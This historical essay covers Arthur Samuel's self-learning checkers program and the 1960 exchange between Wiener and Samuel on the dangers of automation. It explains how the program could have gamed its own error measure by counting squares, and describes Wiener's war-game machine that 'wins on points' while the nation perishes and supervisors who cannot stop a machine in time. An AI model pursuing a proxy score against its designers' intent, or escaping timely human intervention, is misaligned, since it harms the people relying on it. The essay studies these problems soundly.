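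A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move. Samuel's program tested for this separately and otherwise scored positions with a weighted sum like Shannon's, whose most important term was the difference in pieces. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and up to twenty if captures were pending. It took about 30 seconds per move.

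Samuel called his first method rote learning. The program saved the positions it encountered, together with the scores it had found by looking ahead. Suppose the search always stops after three moves, and one of the final positions is already saved. Its score came from looking three moves further, so the new search in effect reaches six moves ahead. The program then saves this better score too, and a search in a later game may use it to reach nine.

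With saved scores alone, the program could reach a winning position and then fail to pursue the win. Two kings against one, for example, is nearly always a winning position. Once the program had stored all such positions as wins, every move it considered led to another win, and nothing in the scores favored the move that would finish the game. Samuel solved this by moving a score slightly closer to zero for each move between the present position and the one scored. If a win is worth 100 and each move takes off 1, a win three moves away scores 97 and a win nine moves away scores 91, so the program takes the quicker one. A loss three moves away scores −97 and a loss nine moves away scores −91, so the program delays losing. Samuel called this a sense of direction, and said that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

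To discard positions it rarely used, the program also gave each saved position an age, which went up at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. It deleted positions whose age reached a limit. After many games, the memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings long before they arrived, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better. Theseus had a similar limitation, since its stored directions were useless in squares it had never visited.

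### His second method: adjusting the weights

For positions that the program had never seen, Samuel had it revise the formula itself. The formula contained the difference in pieces and 16 other terms, such as mobility. The program picked these 16 from a list of 38 and set their weights.

To do this, the program needed a way to tell whether a formula was good, but its only measure was the formula it was trying to improve. Samuel got around this by using the fact that the formula's accuracy matters less the further the program looks ahead. Even with a formula that does little more than count pieces, the program will detect a trap three moves away if its search reaches the capture. The score found by looking ahead is therefore usually more accurate than the score of the current board, and the program can use the first to correct the second.

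Suppose the program scores a position at +4, and looking ahead at its next turn gives +10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, so the first score was probably too low. The program then gives more weight to terms that contributed positively to that score and less to terms that contributed negatively. If delta is negative, it does the reverse. This is negative feedback applied to the scoring formula, with the program's own later score as the standard.

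The program did not make these changes directly. For each term it kept a number C between −1 and 1, showing how well the sign of the term had agreed with the sign of delta. After each move it calculated

new C = old C + (±1 − old C)/N

with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. N was 16 at first and later grew to as much as 256, so that a few games could not overturn long experience. A new term that starts at zero and agrees ten times in a row reaches about 0.48, and one disagreement then brings it down to 0.38. The program turned these numbers into weights by powers of two. A term with a C of 0.6, three times that of a term at 0.2, got 2 to the power 3, or eight times, its weight. If C became negative, the program reversed the sign of the term. Terms that repeatedly had the lowest C went to the back of the reserve list, and others took their places.

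Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program reduced Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel needed such a drastic change because small adjustments could leave Alpha stuck with a mediocre formula that was better than any similar one but much worse than some very different ones. The homeostat also had a slow loop that made large changes when a fast one had failed, but it discarded its old settings completely, while Alpha kept most of its formula.

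### The term the program could not change

Samuel did not let the program alter the weight or the sign of the difference in pieces. He gave two reasons.

One was that this term defined the program's goal. With its sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. The experimenter therefore had to fix the sign, which Samuel described as one of the instructions defining the machine's task.

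He gave the other reason in a footnote. The program adjusted its scoring formula to make a position's immediate score agree with the score it got by looking ahead. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would make the two scores agree perfectly, because the number of squares never changes. Delta would always be zero, so the program would correct nothing and learn nothing about checkers. Including the difference in pieces prevents this, because captures change that difference.

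The footnote applies to any machine that corrects itself by its own standard. Samuel wanted good play, but his program reduced the difference between two scores, and it could do that without playing any better. He noticed this and prevented it by fixing one term of the score himself. Even that term, which measured piece advantage, only approximated his goal, since a player can win by sacrificing pieces, and the program could allow for this only when its search reached far enough ahead.

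### What the tests showed

In the first series of tests, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8 to 14 | 6 | 1 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15 to 21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22 to 28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching a better-than-average player |

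Alpha lost most of the last seven games even though the program was playing better than ever. Its opponent, Beta, was also improving, because it took over Alpha's formula whenever Alpha won.

The learning was fast but unstable, and at least twenty different terms had the largest weight at some point. Samuel compared the oscillations of an earlier version to those of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He traced part of the remaining trouble to bad play by the opponent. If Beta blundered, Alpha's position improved, and Alpha's formula got undeserved credit. The program also tended to credit the position just before a spectacular capture instead of the quiet moves that had made it possible. After Samuel corrected for these faults, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because for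 some of the time a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula.

Samuel concluded that with 8 or 10 hours of practice, a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer. His tests do not show how much better, since they mostly matched Alpha against Beta. After 28 games, the program still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a "double corner", a part of the board where it is hard to trap.

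In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that a new scoring method had greatly improved his checkers program, but wrote that it still could not outplay masters. In a draft of August 1980, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he admitted that the new method had never fulfilled his hopes. Even players well below master strength had learned to steer the program into positions that it handled very badly. He added that the program's ability to learn by adjusting weights was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of any merit in the procedure.

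### Wiener's warning

Wiener gave a lecture on automation in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He set out to refute a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. People who held this belief also tended to think that a machine must always stay under human control.

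Wiener's main evidence was the IBM checkers program. He wrote that such machines could clearly beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, slightly longer than Samuel's own figure. The list of factors they could use was fixed, but their tactics and the weights they arrived at were often unforeseen. He explained this by distinguishing levels of policy. If a machine's weights never change, its opponent can learn its habits and use the same trick in every game. The old tricks may stop working if the machine reviews past games and changes its weights. A further level would determine how much of the past was still relevant. Each level needs a longer record than the one below, and Wiener knew of no level at which machines would have to stop.

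Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that the understanding might come too late. Samuel's figures illustrate the difference in speed between machine and person. His learning program needed about 9 milliseconds to make a move on its internal board and score the result, so it could examine roughly 3,000 positions in 30 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each position would need more than eight hours to check one move.

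Wiener treated human supervision as a feedback loop, which can fail for lack of timely information. A supervisor who has the power to stop a machine may not know that he should use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he gets no proper signals about the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of a factory set to make as many bottles as possible. By the time its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have ruined him. The long delay in learning of the mistake causes the damage, even if the machinery is not especially fast.

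Wiener's most alarming example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. He thought it quite likely that someone would use one. The machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for who wins. Suppose the rules give a point for each enemy city destroyed and take one away for each city lost. Destroying fifty enemy cities while losing forty-nine would then win by a point. The better the machine learned, the more reliably it would find policies like this, and Wiener warned that it could win on points even if the nation did not survive.

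In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy uses magic to make a broom carry water but cannot make it stop. His master returns just in time to save him from drowning. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it. The boy set no limit on the amount of water, and he gave the order to something he could not stop. Either mistake alone would have done much less harm. Wiener also retold the story of the monkey's paw, which grants three wishes. A man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for the death of his son in a factory.

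Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot stop in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". We can therefore be safe either by keeping the ability to intervene or by getting the purpose right. Samuel's checkers program easily met the first condition. He could interrupt it and change any of its settings by hand, and at worst it would lose a game while he found out what was wrong.

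The article's comparison of machines with slaves is weaker. Wiener argued that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He added that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. But a slave already has interests of his own when he is bought. Wiener did not show that a checkers program has any interests, and the rest of his argument does not depend on its having them.

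Wiener repeated the warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, a few weeks before his death. He said that anyone who lets a computer plan a war had better be sure that the criterion of victory is "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". He said he would prefer machines that calculate what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances, and that show when not to push it.

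### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Samuel's answer on 16 September 1960. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is "not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

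Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about originality than they seemed to. When Samuel's program played against itself, it used only the rules of checkers, its learning procedure and its list of terms. Samuel did not know the final weights until the program produced them, although someone with a copy of the program and unlimited time could have calculated them in advance. He had put them in only in the sense that anyone who can multiply already has the product of every pair of twenty-digit numbers. Wiener's warning depends only on originality of this kind, where the designer cannot foresee what the machine will do, and Samuel's own experiments are good evidence for it. When the program played against people, it also drew on their moves, which Samuel had not supplied. Ashby had used a similar fact to explain how a machine could outplay its designer.

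Wiener and Samuel did disagree about will, and Samuel had good grounds for his side, since nothing in the checkers program could have replaced the goal of winning with another. But his choice between magic and the denial of human will was too narrow. MacKay believed firmly in human responsibility and still thought that an artefact could form its own purposes without magic.

The danger Wiener described remains even if Samuel was right on every point, and the war machine has no will and simply carries out its programmer's intentions "as specified in advance". If the programmer specified a victory on points, the machine will pursue points. The broom in the fable likewise causes trouble by doing exactly what it was told. The wording of an order matters more when the machine is obedient, because the machine will not check whether the order was sensible.

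Samuel's phrase also obscures the difference between what a programmer intends and what he specifies, which his own work had illustrated twice. He intended Beta to take over Alpha's formula, but because of an error in his program, it did not do so for part of the tests. And if he had not included the difference in pieces, a program that followed his instructions perfectly could have ended up counting squares. Samuel could correct such mistakes because he knew what good checkers looked like and had time to watch, but a general with an automatic launching system might have neither advantage.

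Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he wrote comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers for Masani, the editor of Wiener's works. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He thought people who shared Wiener's view were blaming the computer for human failings.

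The record since 1960 counts against anyone who expected an early disaster. It is much weaker evidence against Wiener's conditional claim, which was about machines that act too fast or too irrevocably for people to stop them. In the same comments, Samuel quoted with approval an earlier remark by Wiener that machines threaten us as embodiments of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any will of their own. A badly chosen rule for winning a war is such a shortcoming. The two men were closer on this point than Samuel's tone suggests, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about how worried people ought to be.

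### A new name, and the warning's later readers

By the time Samuel and Wiener argued, their subject was becoming known as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, Shannon and two colleagues had used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project, which took place at Dartmouth College in 1956. They wanted machines that could "use language, form abstractions and concepts" and solve problems then reserved for people, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Wiener's programme was different, and had looked for principles of control common to animals and machines. McCarthy later wrote that he chose the new name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, which he thought concentrated too much on feedback in analogue devices, and partly to avoid having to either follow Wiener or argue with him. As digital computers spread, more and more programmers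 called their work artificial intelligence. Samuel's program belongs to both traditions, since it searched through possible moves on a digital computer and learned by negative feedback.

The name "cybernetics" has largely fallen out of use, but people who work on AI safety now read Wiener's 1960 article as an early account of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice because they closely match the forum's own discussions of AI risk. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose and proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed goals and build them to remain uncertain about what people want. Such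 a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because if they wanted to, that would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.
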